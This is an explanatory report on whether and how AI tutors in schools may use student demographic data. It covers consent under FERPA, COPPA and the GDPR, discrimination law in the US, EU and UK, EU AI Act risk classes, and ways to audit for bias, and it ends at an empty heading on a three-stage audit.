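Collecting as little data as possible can harm students whose needs don't show up in their work. A student who struggles to read may type short, correct answers after a parent has read the questions aloud. Another may stop trying after harsh criticism, and a tutor that keeps no record of this would repeat the criticism each week. In these cases, a short note about the need is worth the privacy risk, especially if the student can see and change it.

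Toolmakers can test whether a doubtful field is needed without using real profiles. They could write prompts about invented students, remove one field at a time, and ask teachers to compare the feedback without knowing which version they are reading. If the teachers see no difference, the company has no good reason to collect the field. If the feedback gets worse, the next step is to try a less revealing substitute, such as a reading level in place of a language label.

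## Who can consent to this use of a student's data?

Even if a field such as English-learner status improves the feedback, someone needs the authority to share that information. US schools can often share student records with an AI company without asking parents. In the European Union, the sharing may be unlawful even if every parent consents.

### What counts as consent

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, which the person can withdraw at any time. Suppose the eighth-grader in the opening example has to use an AI tutor in class, and the school sends home a form: "We use student information to personalise learning. Please sign below."

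A parent who signs this form is hardly informed, because "personalise" could mean that the tutor tracks which skills the student has mastered, or that an AI model receives the student's race and family income. A specific statement such as "We send the AI company your child's English-learner status" would be far more useful than most privacy policies.

The consent form isn't specific either. One signature in September covers all classroom software, so parents can't accept some uses and refuse others. A parent might welcome comments on an essay but object to a chatbot memory that lasts for years, or to a company training its next model on the essay.

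The hardest condition to meet is that consent be freely given. If a student who refuses misses the lesson or loses marks, the family has little real choice. Smaller disadvantages matter too, such as working alone on a worksheet while everyone else gets instant feedback, or annoying the teacher who will grade the essay. Few parents would risk these consequences to keep one line about their child out of a prompt they have never seen.

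Withdrawing consent only helps from that day on. The school can stop sending the student's background details, but the company running the model may keep logs for another month, and it is hard to remove an essay's influence from a model already trained on it. If a label led to easier work for a whole term, withdrawing consent doesn't make up for the harder work the student missed.

### School records in the United States

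The main US law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses identifiable records. Once the student turns 18 or goes to college, the student gives consent instead. The exception that matters most for AI tools lets schools share records with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest in them.

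A company can be a school official. The Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) sets out the change that opened the exception to contractors and other outside parties, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act* (2021) includes online educational services among them. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?*, the company must meet four conditions:

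1. It does work for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
2. The school directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records.
3. The company uses the records only for the purpose for which the school disclosed them, and follows FERPA's limits on passing them on.
4. The company fits the description of a school official in the school's annual notice of FERPA rights.

The exception was still in force in September 2026, according to EdLaw, a website that reproduces the regulations.

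An AI tutor easily meets the first condition, because teachers also explain things and comment on essays. Direct control is harder to show, but a district has a good argument if its contract limits how the company uses the data and sets when it must delete them. A teacher who pastes a student's record into a personal chatbot account probably doesn't, because the school has no say in what happens to the record afterward. The annual notice can describe types of recipients without mentioning AI or specific data fields, so parents could read it carefully and still not know that a language model receives their child's disability category.

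The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* explains that an outside provider can see the records it needs for its job without consent because it is "acting for" the school. FERPA therefore leaves the decision largely to the school. A school could send students' race to an AI tutor without asking anyone if it decided that the tutor had a legitimate educational interest in that information. The school would have trouble defending that decision, given the lack of evidence that race helps a tutor teach.

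### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies rather than schools. It requires a company to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. The eighth-grader in the example is probably 13 or 14 and therefore too old to be covered, but an eleven-year-old who uses the same tutor is covered.

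When a school chooses the software, the company usually has no contact with parents. Since 1999, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has let companies presume that a school has the parents' consent when it authorises data collection. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that districts can still consent in place of parents, as long as the company uses the data only for education.

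The legal basis for letting schools consent for parents is shaky, because COPPA itself doesn't mention schools. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, expressed "substantial reservations" about the practice. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, added that COPPA might require a parent's consent even where state law lets the school decide.

In January 2024, the FTC proposed writing school authorisation into its COPPA rule, which would have settled much of the argument, but it dropped the idea the following year. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains that the Education Department planned to change the FERPA regulations and the FTC wanted to avoid a conflict. The existing guidance therefore still applies. *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (2026) says the next review of the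 rule will deal with age verification.

Since April 2026, the 2025 rule has required companies to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Sending an essay to the company that runs the model seems integral, because the tutor can't comment on the essay otherwise. The FTC does not consider disclosure for training AI integral, so it requires separate consent, which must be "freely given, informed, specific, and unambiguously expressed". A school presumably can't give this consent for parents, since training a company's model is not an educational purpose.

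### Edmodo and the cases since

The FTC's main case about school consent involved Edmodo, an online classroom platform. In May 2023, the FTC accused it of collecting children's data without parental consent, using the data for advertising, and leaving its COPPA duties to schools. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Publishes Proposed Order Against Ed Tech Provider Edmodo*, the complaint also alleged that Edmodo gave schools and teachers too little information and support to carry out those duties.

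Edmodo agreed to an order that barred it from requiring more data than is needed for a student to take part in an activity. The order included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. Edmodo also had to delete any models or algorithms it had built with data collected from students without, in the FTC's words, "school authorization or their parents' verifiable consent". The "or" suggests that the FTC still accepted a school's authorisation for educational uses. But the case was settled, so no judge decided what that authorisation covers.

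Later FTC cases haven't settled this. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* describes two from 2025, against Apitor Technology and the game developer Cognosphere, but neither involved software chosen by a school. The FTC also finalised an order against Illuminate, a school software company that had a data breach in 2021, but that case was about poor security and keeping too much data.

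A related question reached the Ninth Circuit in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (2026). Three mothers accused IXL, whose software was part of their children's curriculum in Kansas, of collecting and making money from their families' data without consent. IXL tried to move the dispute to private arbitration, arguing that the schools had accepted its terms, including an arbitration clause, as the parents' agents.

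The appeals court rejected that argument. IXL relied on a clause in which the schools stated that they had authority to consent, but under California law a party can't prove it is an agent just by saying so. The clause also covered only data collection, not arbitration. The court did not decide whether a school can consent to the data collection itself.

The court was less favorable to the parents on whether they had a choice. They knew about the terms when they sued, and their complaint suggested that their children were still using IXL. The trial judge had found no evidence that this use was voluntary, partly because Kansas children have to attend school. The Ninth Circuit replied that the law also makes drivers buy insurance, and that Kansas requires children to attend school but not to use IXL. It sent the case back and gave the parents the burden of proving that the use was involuntary.

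The insurance comparison is weak because drivers can choose between insurers, but a ten-year-old can't choose different maths software from the rest of the class. The decision sets no precedent and concerns contract terms rather than privacy consent. Still, it leaves open the possibility that parents accept a company's terms by letting their child do the assigned work.

Google has also relied on schools' consent. In 2020, a federal judge dismissed New Mexico's COPPA case against the company. According to the ruling, as quoted in Claims Journal, the law requires only "any reasonable effort" to notify parents and get their consent. Five years later, Google used a similar argument against a lawsuit by parents, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). The parents replied that Google had never obtained meaningful consent from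 them.

Some state laws focus on the contract between the school and the company. IAPP's *Google may still face penalties after BIPA violation claims dismissed* (2022) reports that Illinois's Student Online Personal Protection Act requires education technology companies to make agreements directly with schools. A judge ruled that Google may have violated this law, although COPPA overrode a separate claim under the state's biometric privacy law. Such an agreement can set firm limits on a company, but the school still signs it.

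### Why European schools rarely rely on consent

A high school in the northern Swedish town of Skellefteå tried using facial recognition to take attendance. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 students as they entered the classroom, and software compared the images with stored photos of their faces. The school board estimated that this could save 17,280 hours a year.

The board took some care over privacy, and few AI tools offer families as many safeguards. According to the Swedish regulator's decision, Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the board kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cupboard. Parents or guardians gave explicit approval, students who declined could use the ordinary roll call, and anyone could withdraw.

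The regulator still rejected the consent as invalid because students depend on their school for grades, financial support and access to later study or work, which made the balance of power too unequal. It fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about €20,000. A Swedish court upheld the fine, as MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reports.

The decision may have overridden the choice of some families who were happy with the cameras, but a regulator can't easily tell which parents agreed freely and which were worried about seeming difficult. Datainspektionen accepted that consent might work for school photographs, where much less is at stake. A compulsory AI tutor is closer to attendance monitoring, especially if its comments affect grades, while an optional homework helper falls in between. Calling the tutor a pilot wouldn't help, because the GDPR has no exception for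 trials.

Public schools in the EU therefore usually rely on a different legal basis, called public task. Under Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR, they can process personal data when this is necessary for a task in the public interest that has a basis in law, such as teaching or recording attendance. Parents don't have to consent, but the school must be able to show that it needs the data, which would be hard to show for the low-income line in the opening example. Families can object under Article 21, and the school must then stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

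Article 9 requires a second justification for using sensitive data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. Health covers many disabilities. Article 9 doesn't list family income or first language, although first language can reveal ethnicity. To tell an AI tutor that a student is Black or has dyslexia, a school would need both a legal basis under Article 6 and one of the exceptions in Article 9.

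Two of these exceptions are explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in law. Explicit consent raises the same problem of unequal power as in Skellefteå. The public interest exception requires the use of the data to be necessary and proportionate, with safeguards. In Skellefteå, the regulator found that Swedish law gave schools a basis for recording attendance, but no clear basis for using sensitive data to do it. A school has a reasonable case for using health data to provide support that a disabled student is entitled to, but a much weaker case for adding ethnicity to every prompt.

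The UK kept the same structure after leaving the EU. Like EU countries, it also has a separate age of consent for online services. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, the default age is 16, but countries can lower it to 13, as Sweden and the UK did in 2018. Below that age, a parent must consent. These ages apply only when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent. A 14-year-old in Britain may be old enough to consent to a chatbot's use of their data at home, but they still can't freely consent to a tutor that their school requires them to use.

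### Records, chats and guesses

Consent also works differently depending on where a detail comes from.

| Source | Example | How COPPA applies to a child under 13 | Main difficulty with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| School records | An English-learner label | It covers only information collected from the child, so not this | Parents may not know that the school shared it |
| The student, in a chat | "English is my third language" | It applies | Parents can't know in advance what their child will type |
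| The model | "Probably dyslexic", saved to memory | Less clear, because the child never supplied this fact | Nobody can agree to a specific guess before the model makes it |

School records are the easiest to handle because the school knows which fields it plans to share, so it can list them and let families object to any of them. This matters more because COPPA covers information collected "from a child", which does not include a label from the district's database, even when the student is nine.

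A student who volunteers a fact in a chat usually wants a better answer. It seems reasonable to treat the message as permission to use the fact in that conversation, but not to store it for years or combine it with school records. Students also write about other people, and a thirteen-year-old can't consent for a mother whose illness they mention in an essay.

Consent works worst for what a tool infers about a student. A parent could agree in advance that a tutor may "draw conclusions about learning", but that could cover almost anything. Under the GDPR, a guess about an identifiable student is still personal data. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation counts as sensitive. By the same logic, a saved note that a student is probably dyslexic may need an Article 9 exception, even if nobody at the school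 entered it. The simplest solution is for companies to stop their tools from saving guesses about sensitive attributes. If a tool needs to save one, the student should be able to see and delete it.

### Would asking every parent work?

The best argument for letting schools decide is practical. A school with 600 students and 40 apps would need 24,000 separate answers from parents, and many more if it asked about each type of data. PIPC, a student privacy group, warns in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts* that moving away from school consent could lead teachers to give up on educational software and would leave parents to assess complicated risks themselves. It calls the FTC's reason for dropping its proposal "a flimsy excuse". Goldman, in *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, points out that someone would also have to do a job nobody wants, which is checking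 that the person giving consent is the child's parent.

A district can also negotiate terms with a company that a parent can't. If the contract bans training AI on student data and sets a deadline for deleting it, every student benefits, including those whose parents never read the forms. This is a good reason to let schools choose the software, but a weaker reason to let them send a student's ethnicity or diagnosis without consent, because most tools can work without these details and schools would rarely need to ask for it.

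One compromise is to tell families more without asking for their permission. In November 2026, Anthropic signed a binding agreement with the American Federation of Teachers and its New York City branch. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that the company must explain to schools and families what data its products collect and where the products fall short. It may use student data only for authorised educational purposes. This should help, but a description of the data collected can still be vague. An example prompt with the student details highlighted would be much clearer.

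An opt-out lets a family refuse, which notice alone does not, provided the student gets an equally good alternative, with the same lesson, similar feedback and no effect on marks. For an AI tutor, the best alternative may be the same tutor without the background details. The eighth-grader's parents could then refuse to let the tutor use the English-learner label, and their child would still get comments on the essay like the rest of the class. This would also cost the school much less than a separate lesson.

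A rule can require the student's own agreement, often called assent, as well as an adult's permission. England and Wales already have a rule like this for biometric data such as fingerprints, which some schools use for lunch payments. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, a school needs written consent from at least one parent and must offer a reasonable alternative. It must stop using the data if a child under 18 objects, even if the parents have consented. A similar rule for AI tutors could let a teenager keep a dyslexia diagnosis out of the prompt even if their parents had agreed to share it.

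Assent has limits, since a bored student will click "OK" on almost anything, and a seven-year-old can't judge what a company might do with a diagnosis. Opt-outs are also weak, because parents who work nights or read little English may be the least likely to see the form, and their children often have the labels in question. If a tool doesn't need a sensitive detail, it is safer to leave that field off unless the family turns it on.

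## What do discrimination law and AI law allow?

Discrimination law can forbid a use of a student's background even when a parent has consented to it. It applies when a school treats a student differently because of a protected attribute, meaning a demographic attribute that the law names, such as race, sex or disability. This is called intentional discrimination in the United States and direct discrimination in Europe. Discrimination law also applies when a rule or system that appears neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, which is called disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in Europe.

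If an AI tutor's prompt includes "The student is Black" and the tutor therefore holds back criticism it would have given a White student for the same essay, that is direct discrimination.

A tutor given only a student's postcode might write simpler explanations for an area where most of the district's Black students live. A Black student and a White student on the same street would get the same explanations, so race wouldn't decide how the tutor treated them. But a larger share of Black students would get the simpler version, which may be disparate impact. If someone chose the postcode as a stand-in for race, the discrimination would be intentional.

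### Race, sex and disability in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all public schools and most colleges. Its regulations also cover what a school does through contractors, so it makes little difference whether a teacher or a software company adds the line about race. Public schools must also follow the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. If they classify students by race, they have to show that this serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few classifications pass that test, and those that fail are unlawful even if the school meant well.

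In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that favouring some applicants because of race disadvantaged others, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes. A university must treat an applicant "based on his or her experiences as an individual", though it may consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

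The case did not involve software, so applying it to an AI tutor is an inference. The objection to stereotypes applies well, because a tutor that receives only the word "Black" has only a stereotype on which to base any change. The objection about winners and losers applies to gifted programmes but not to essay comments, since praising one student doesn't prevent the tutor from praising another. A school might argue that it merely passed on a field from its records and never asked for different teaching. Tan and colleagues' results would make that defence harder, and the school would still have to explain why it sent the field. A public school that puts race in a tutor's prompt is taking a serious legal risk for no proven benefit.

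Sex discrimination has its own statute, Title IX, and a slightly looser constitutional test. A public school needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification" for treating boys and girls differently, and it can't rely on broad generalisations about their talents. A long-standing Title IX regulation also bars schools from using different counselling materials for each sex, except where this is essential to eliminate sex bias. An AI counsellor that suggests different careers when given a student's sex would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

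Disability law is different because treating all students the same can be illegal. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act require schools to make reasonable changes for disabled students, and special-education law entitles many of them to a plan designed around their own needs. A school may therefore have to instruct an AI tutor to read maths problems aloud to a student. That doesn't mean the school may tell the tutor that the student "has dyslexia" and let the model decide how to adapt, because a guess based on a diagnosis isn't an individual plan.

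Similarly, a 1974 federal law, the Equal Educational Opportunities Act, requires schools to take appropriate action to help English learners overcome language barriers. Translating instructions could count as appropriate action, but commenting on an English learner's spelling and not on their argument probably couldn't.

### Disparate impact after the federal changes

The postcode prompt has become much harder to challenge at federal level. In 2001, in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, the Supreme Court held that individuals can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact alone. Federal agencies could still investigate, until they changed their own rules:

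- In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts".
- The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations on 10 December.
- The Education Department followed on 24 July 2026 with the U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), which took effect the same day.

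Under a new rule, the Education Department's civil rights office will pursue only claims of intentional discrimination, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) report in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*. They expect a legal challenge.

The U.S. Department of Education argues that disparate-impact rules let demographic data alone prove a violation, and that this pushed schools to consider race to balance their numbers. This concern is fair because a gap between groups can have many causes, and some ways of closing it would treat students differently by race. But intent is a poor test for software. If a model picks up a link between postcodes and reading levels from its training text, students in areas linked to lower reading levels get weaker teaching even if nobody intended it. Education Week (2026) also describes a "compliance effect" that may now disappear,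 in which schools that expected an investigation had a reason to look for gaps before anyone complained.

Some protection remains. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) notes that unequal results can still serve as evidence of intent to discriminate. The head of the National School Boards Association told K-12 Dive that the federal change doesn't override state laws, state constitutions or local school board policies. In Illinois, for example, people can sue public bodies over methods that have a discriminatory effect by race, national origin or gender. The July rule changed only the Title VI regulations, so it didn't affect the disability statutes.

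The Education Department's guidance on AI is little help in deciding what student information to put in a prompt. A July 2025 letter lets schools spend federal money on AI tutoring and similar tools if they follow existing law, but it doesn't explain which student details a tool may receive. In November 2024, the Department's civil rights office published examples of AI uses that might lead to an investigation, such as a cheating detector that wrongly flags essays by English learners. That document came out under the previous administration, so it isn't a reliable guide to enforcement in 2026.

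### What the EU AI Act covers

In the European Union, the postcode prompt can still be unlawful by itself. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers education and bans both direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin. A practice that disadvantages an ethnic group is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice applied the race equality directive to a company that treated people differently by location. The electricity company had put its meters six metres up in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to ethnicity, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless it was justified. An AI tutor that simplifies its explanations for students in one postcode raises much the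 same question. Students rely mainly on national law for protection against discrimination in schools based on sex, disability or religion, because the EU's equality directives cover these grounds mostly at work.

The AI Act adds rules for the software itself and lists four education uses as high-risk. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

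| Listed use | High-risk example | Example outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission or assigning students | Software that assigns children to public schools | A chatbot that answers general questions about admission |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | A tool that proposes marks counting towards a final grade | A tutor that adjusts difficulty to a student's performance |
| Assessing the level of education a student should get | A placement test that recommends a beginner or advanced class | A tool students use themselves to get ideas for next year's courses |
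| Monitoring students during tests | Software that looks for cheating in an online exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

Most everyday tutoring therefore falls outside the high-risk category. The draft's example of a learning companion for neurodivergent students, which reads text aloud, enlarges fonts and allows extra time, also falls outside it. Software that uses test results and medical history to sort students into special-education programmes is high-risk.

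A system's category can change with how a school uses its output. In the draft's example, a learning assistant produces a report after each unit. If teachers use those reports when setting final grades, the assistant is high-risk, even though it mostly gives ordinary feedback. Having a teacher approve the results doesn't change the category. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as averaging marks, but it never exempts a system in one of these categories that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them.

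Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on what its maker intends it for. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could grade with it. But under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a school that turns a general tool into a placement system can take on the maker's duties, which few schools would be able to carry out.

The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test its accuracy. The school has to assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and inform the people affected by its decisions. Public schools must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Students can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

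Under Article 26, a school that controls the input data, including what goes into prompts, must ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. If a school added family income to a grading prompt, it would have to explain how income is relevant to the quality of an essay.

None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for education to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A state school could therefore use an unchanged placement tool without these safeguards for almost four more years, and a private school might be able to do so indefinitely. One reason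 for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest were still in development.

Since February 2025, the EU has banned most systems that infer students' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. An AI tutor that infers boredom from a student's face through a webcam is therefore probably already illegal in EU schools.

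The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for consultation until 23 July 2026 and might still change. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### Decisions made only by software

The GDPR has an older rule on automated decisions, which applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to, all with safeguards. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, and the GDPR's introduction states that solely automated decisions with such effects should not concern a child.

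Rejecting an applicant or putting a student in a lower maths course for a year is probably a significant decision, but assigning one easier worksheet hardly is. Having a teacher approve the decision may not be enough to avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others "draw strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a school whose teachers accept nearly every placement the software recommends might be making automated decisions, even though a person confirms each one.

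### The Equality Act and British product standards

In England, Scotland and Wales, the Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect discrimination against pupils by race, sex, disability, religion and several other attributes. Good intentions are no defence to direct race discrimination, so they don't excuse a tutor that softens its criticism for Black pupils. The Act allows proportionate "positive action" to overcome a disadvantage linked to an attribute. A school could perhaps defend a mentoring scheme this way, but withholding criticism doesn't overcome any disadvantage.

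As in the US, disability is an exception. Schools must make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils, and treating them more favourably isn't discrimination against anyone else.

British discrimination law deals fairly well with opaque software. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a promotion test that Black and minority ethnic staff and older staff failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. The court held that the staff had to show that the test disadvantaged them, but not why, and that the employer could then try to justify it. Pupils and parents would benefit from the same approach, because they usually can't find out why a model treats a group differently.

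However, the Act's rules for schools cover how a school delivers the curriculum, not the curriculum's content. A company might argue that the difficulty of a maths problem counts as content. This argument seems wrong when pupils in one class get different problems because of who they are, but no court has ruled on it.

The Department for Education also has product safety standards for generative AI in schools, first published as "expectations" in January 2025 and expanded a year later. They cover harmful content, monitoring, security, privacy, testing, governance and now children's cognitive and emotional development. Under the standards, developers should test their products with a diverse and realistic range of users, which might reveal biased feedback. But none of the headings deals with bias between groups, and a product could meet the standards without anyone having compared its output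 for different pupils. The standards are guidance for schools and suppliers, and a pupil can't sue over them.

The UK has also loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people and let them challenge the result or get a human to review it. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, but not to those based on income.

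South Korea has a rule similar to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes AI that evaluates students from nursery to secondary school as "high-impact" and requires risk management, explanation and human supervision for it. A homework tutor probably isn't covered unless its results are used in an evaluation.

### Easier maths for low-income pupils

In a hypothetical school of 200 pupils, 50 are from an ethnic minority. The school has marked 30 of those 50 as low-income, and 30 of the other 150. If its AI tool gives easier mathematics to every pupil marked as low-income, 60% of the minority pupils get easier work, compared with 20% of the rest.

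The complaint that the tool discriminates against poor children is the weakest one legally, because income isn't a protected attribute in US federal civil rights law, the EU's equality directives or the Equality Act. French law, however, has banned discrimination based on economic vulnerability since 2016. In Scotland and Wales, some public bodies must consider socio-economic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions, but this duty doesn't give an individual pupil a claim. In most places, a family would have to base its claim on the ethnic gap instead.

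| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is income a protected attribute? | Not in federal law | Not in EU directives, but in some national laws | No |
| Is the ethnic gap enough to make the school justify itself? | Not under Title VI, but perhaps under state law | Yes | Yes |
| Do AI rules apply? | No federal rule specific to tutoring | High-risk duties from December 2027, if the tool sets the level of education | Non-binding product standards |

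In the **United States**, the family would have to show that the school chose the income marker at least partly because of its effect on minority pupils. The Supreme Court held in a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans that knowing about the effect isn't enough. A claim about income alone would face the most lenient constitutional test, under which the school needs only a rational reason for using the marker. That poorer pupils score lower on average might be reason enough, even if it fits a particular child badly.

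Schools can also use income to widen opportunities. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld an admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school that counted low family income in an applicant's favour, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Federal law leaves room both for giving poor pupils a better chance of advanced work and for giving them easier work, though the two are very different.

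**European Union.** The gap of 60% to 20% would probably be enough to require the school to justify the tool. The closest precedent comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court but whose rulings bind all EU members. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), 18 Roma children from Ostrava had been placed in special schools with a simpler curriculum, mostly on the basis of the same psychological tests used for other children. Roma children in Ostrava were about 27 times as likely as others to be placed in such schools. The court found indirect discrimination and did not accept the parents' consent as a defence.

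The school could argue that low-income pupils start further behind and that easier work stops them from giving up. That aim is legitimate, but the method is hard to defend as necessary, because the tool could choose problems based on each pupil's own answers instead. A low-income pupil at the top of the class would then get hard problems.

It is less clear whether the tool is high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission's draft excludes software that adjusts difficulty "based on a student's performance", and this tool uses income. But falling outside that example doesn't make a system high-risk unless it also performs one of the four listed uses. Choosing a pupil's maths course would count as assessing the appropriate level of education, while choosing the next exercise probably wouldn't. The draft also mentions choosing the next "training module", which could mean a course or an exercise.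 A tool that picks slightly easier exercises every day might keep a pupil out of the advanced course without recommending a course.

**United Kingdom.** The analysis of indirect discrimination is much the same, and the school would again struggle to explain why it didn't use the pupil's own work. State schools must also consider equality when they choose a tool like this. A school that had never checked which pupils were getting the easier problems could breach that duty even if it could justify the tool.

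A search found no decided case in any of these legal systems about demographic details in an AI prompt. The nearest British dispute ended before a court could rule on it. In August 2020, after England cancelled its exams because of COVID-19, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. After protests and threats of legal action, the government went back to the teachers' grades within days.

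Those students could compare two grades and see a change, but a pupil who gets easier maths has nothing to compare it with. In the EU and the UK, once there is enough evidence to suggest discrimination, the school must disprove it. But the family first has to learn that the prompt included the income marker.

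## How can bias be tested and reduced without putting demographics in the prompt?

A school that keeps race and disability out of its prompts still needs to know whether its AI tutor serves all groups of students equally well. It needs demographic data to compare the groups, but then it has to protect information that could hurt students if it leaked.

In a Dutch case that illustrates the first problem, the national education agency used a risk score to decide which students to investigate for misusing grants. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (2025) that the system relied on age, type of education and distance, which can have a hidden link with ethnicity. They suggest testing how well these factors predict ethnicity, which requires data on ethnicity. Statistics Netherlands eventually supplied group totals, which showed that the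 agency had selected students with a non-European migration background more often than others.

The main reasons not to collect demographic data, according to IAPP, are that stored data can leak or add to stigma, and that an organisation could abuse its permission to hold them. Talk slides published by France's privacy regulator, CNIL (2023), add that collecting the data can have a "chilling effect". The data may also be wrong, and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam warns that errors make a bias test less valid.

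Testing a tutor for bias and personalising its lessons are separate uses of data, so although an auditor needs to know which students are English learners, that information doesn't need to be in the tutor's prompt.

### Keeping the audit data away from the tutor

Suppose the tutor's log identifies a student only as S-4817. A separate audit store, with its own logins, records that S-4817 is an English learner. Once a term, an analyst links the two and reports only the averages for each group. The tutor's software has no access to the store, so the label never reaches a prompt or the company that runs the model.

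The school must also not use the audit store for other purposes. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of an employer that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then uses them for something else, which would break both the AI Act and the GDPR. A school that let its AI tutor read the audit store would have much the same problem.

US public schools already hold most of the demographic data, since federal law requires states to report test results by race, sex, disability, English-learner status and economic disadvantage. Many European schools have no record of ethnicity and would have to ask. Making the questions voluntary gives families a choice, but those most worried about discrimination may be the least likely to answer. When UPchieve tested its maths assessment, it let students choose several races or write in their own. It then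 treated each combination as a separate group, which respected students' answers but made small groups smaller.

Erasmus University Rotterdam describes another option, in which a trusted, neutral third party, such as a national statistics office, holds the sensitive data, runs the analysis and shares only the results. The school then doesn't have to hold the data, but a single school would struggle to arrange this. Group results can also reveal individuals. If only one student in a year group uses large print, the "average" for large-print users is that student's score, so the school shouldn't publish results for very small groups.

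### What the EU AI Act allows

Even an audit needs an exception from the GDPR's limits on sensitive data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally provided one, but only for makers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers makers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI, including schools. Article 4a already applies, although the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet.

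A school can use Article 4a only when this is strictly necessary to find or correct biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough.
2. The school limits reuse by technical means and protects the data with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
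3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the school documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The school deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The school's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data wouldn't work.

The first condition means an audit should start with invented student records. The fourth complicates outside audits, because it is unclear whether a university working under the school's instructions counts as another party. The cautious solution is for the school to run the auditor's program on its own computers and share only group averages. Sex and family income aren't sensitive data in this legal sense, so the school can test for gaps between those groups under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

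In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for processing under the wider permission to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to The National Law Review. The final text does require strict necessity, but the digital rights group EDRi concludes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the new law weakens or complicates the safeguards.

A school can also choose not to test for bias, because Article 4a doesn't require it to. National equality bodies can now get documents about an AI system through the authority that enforces the Act, but those documents may not include a bias audit.

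### An audit in three stages

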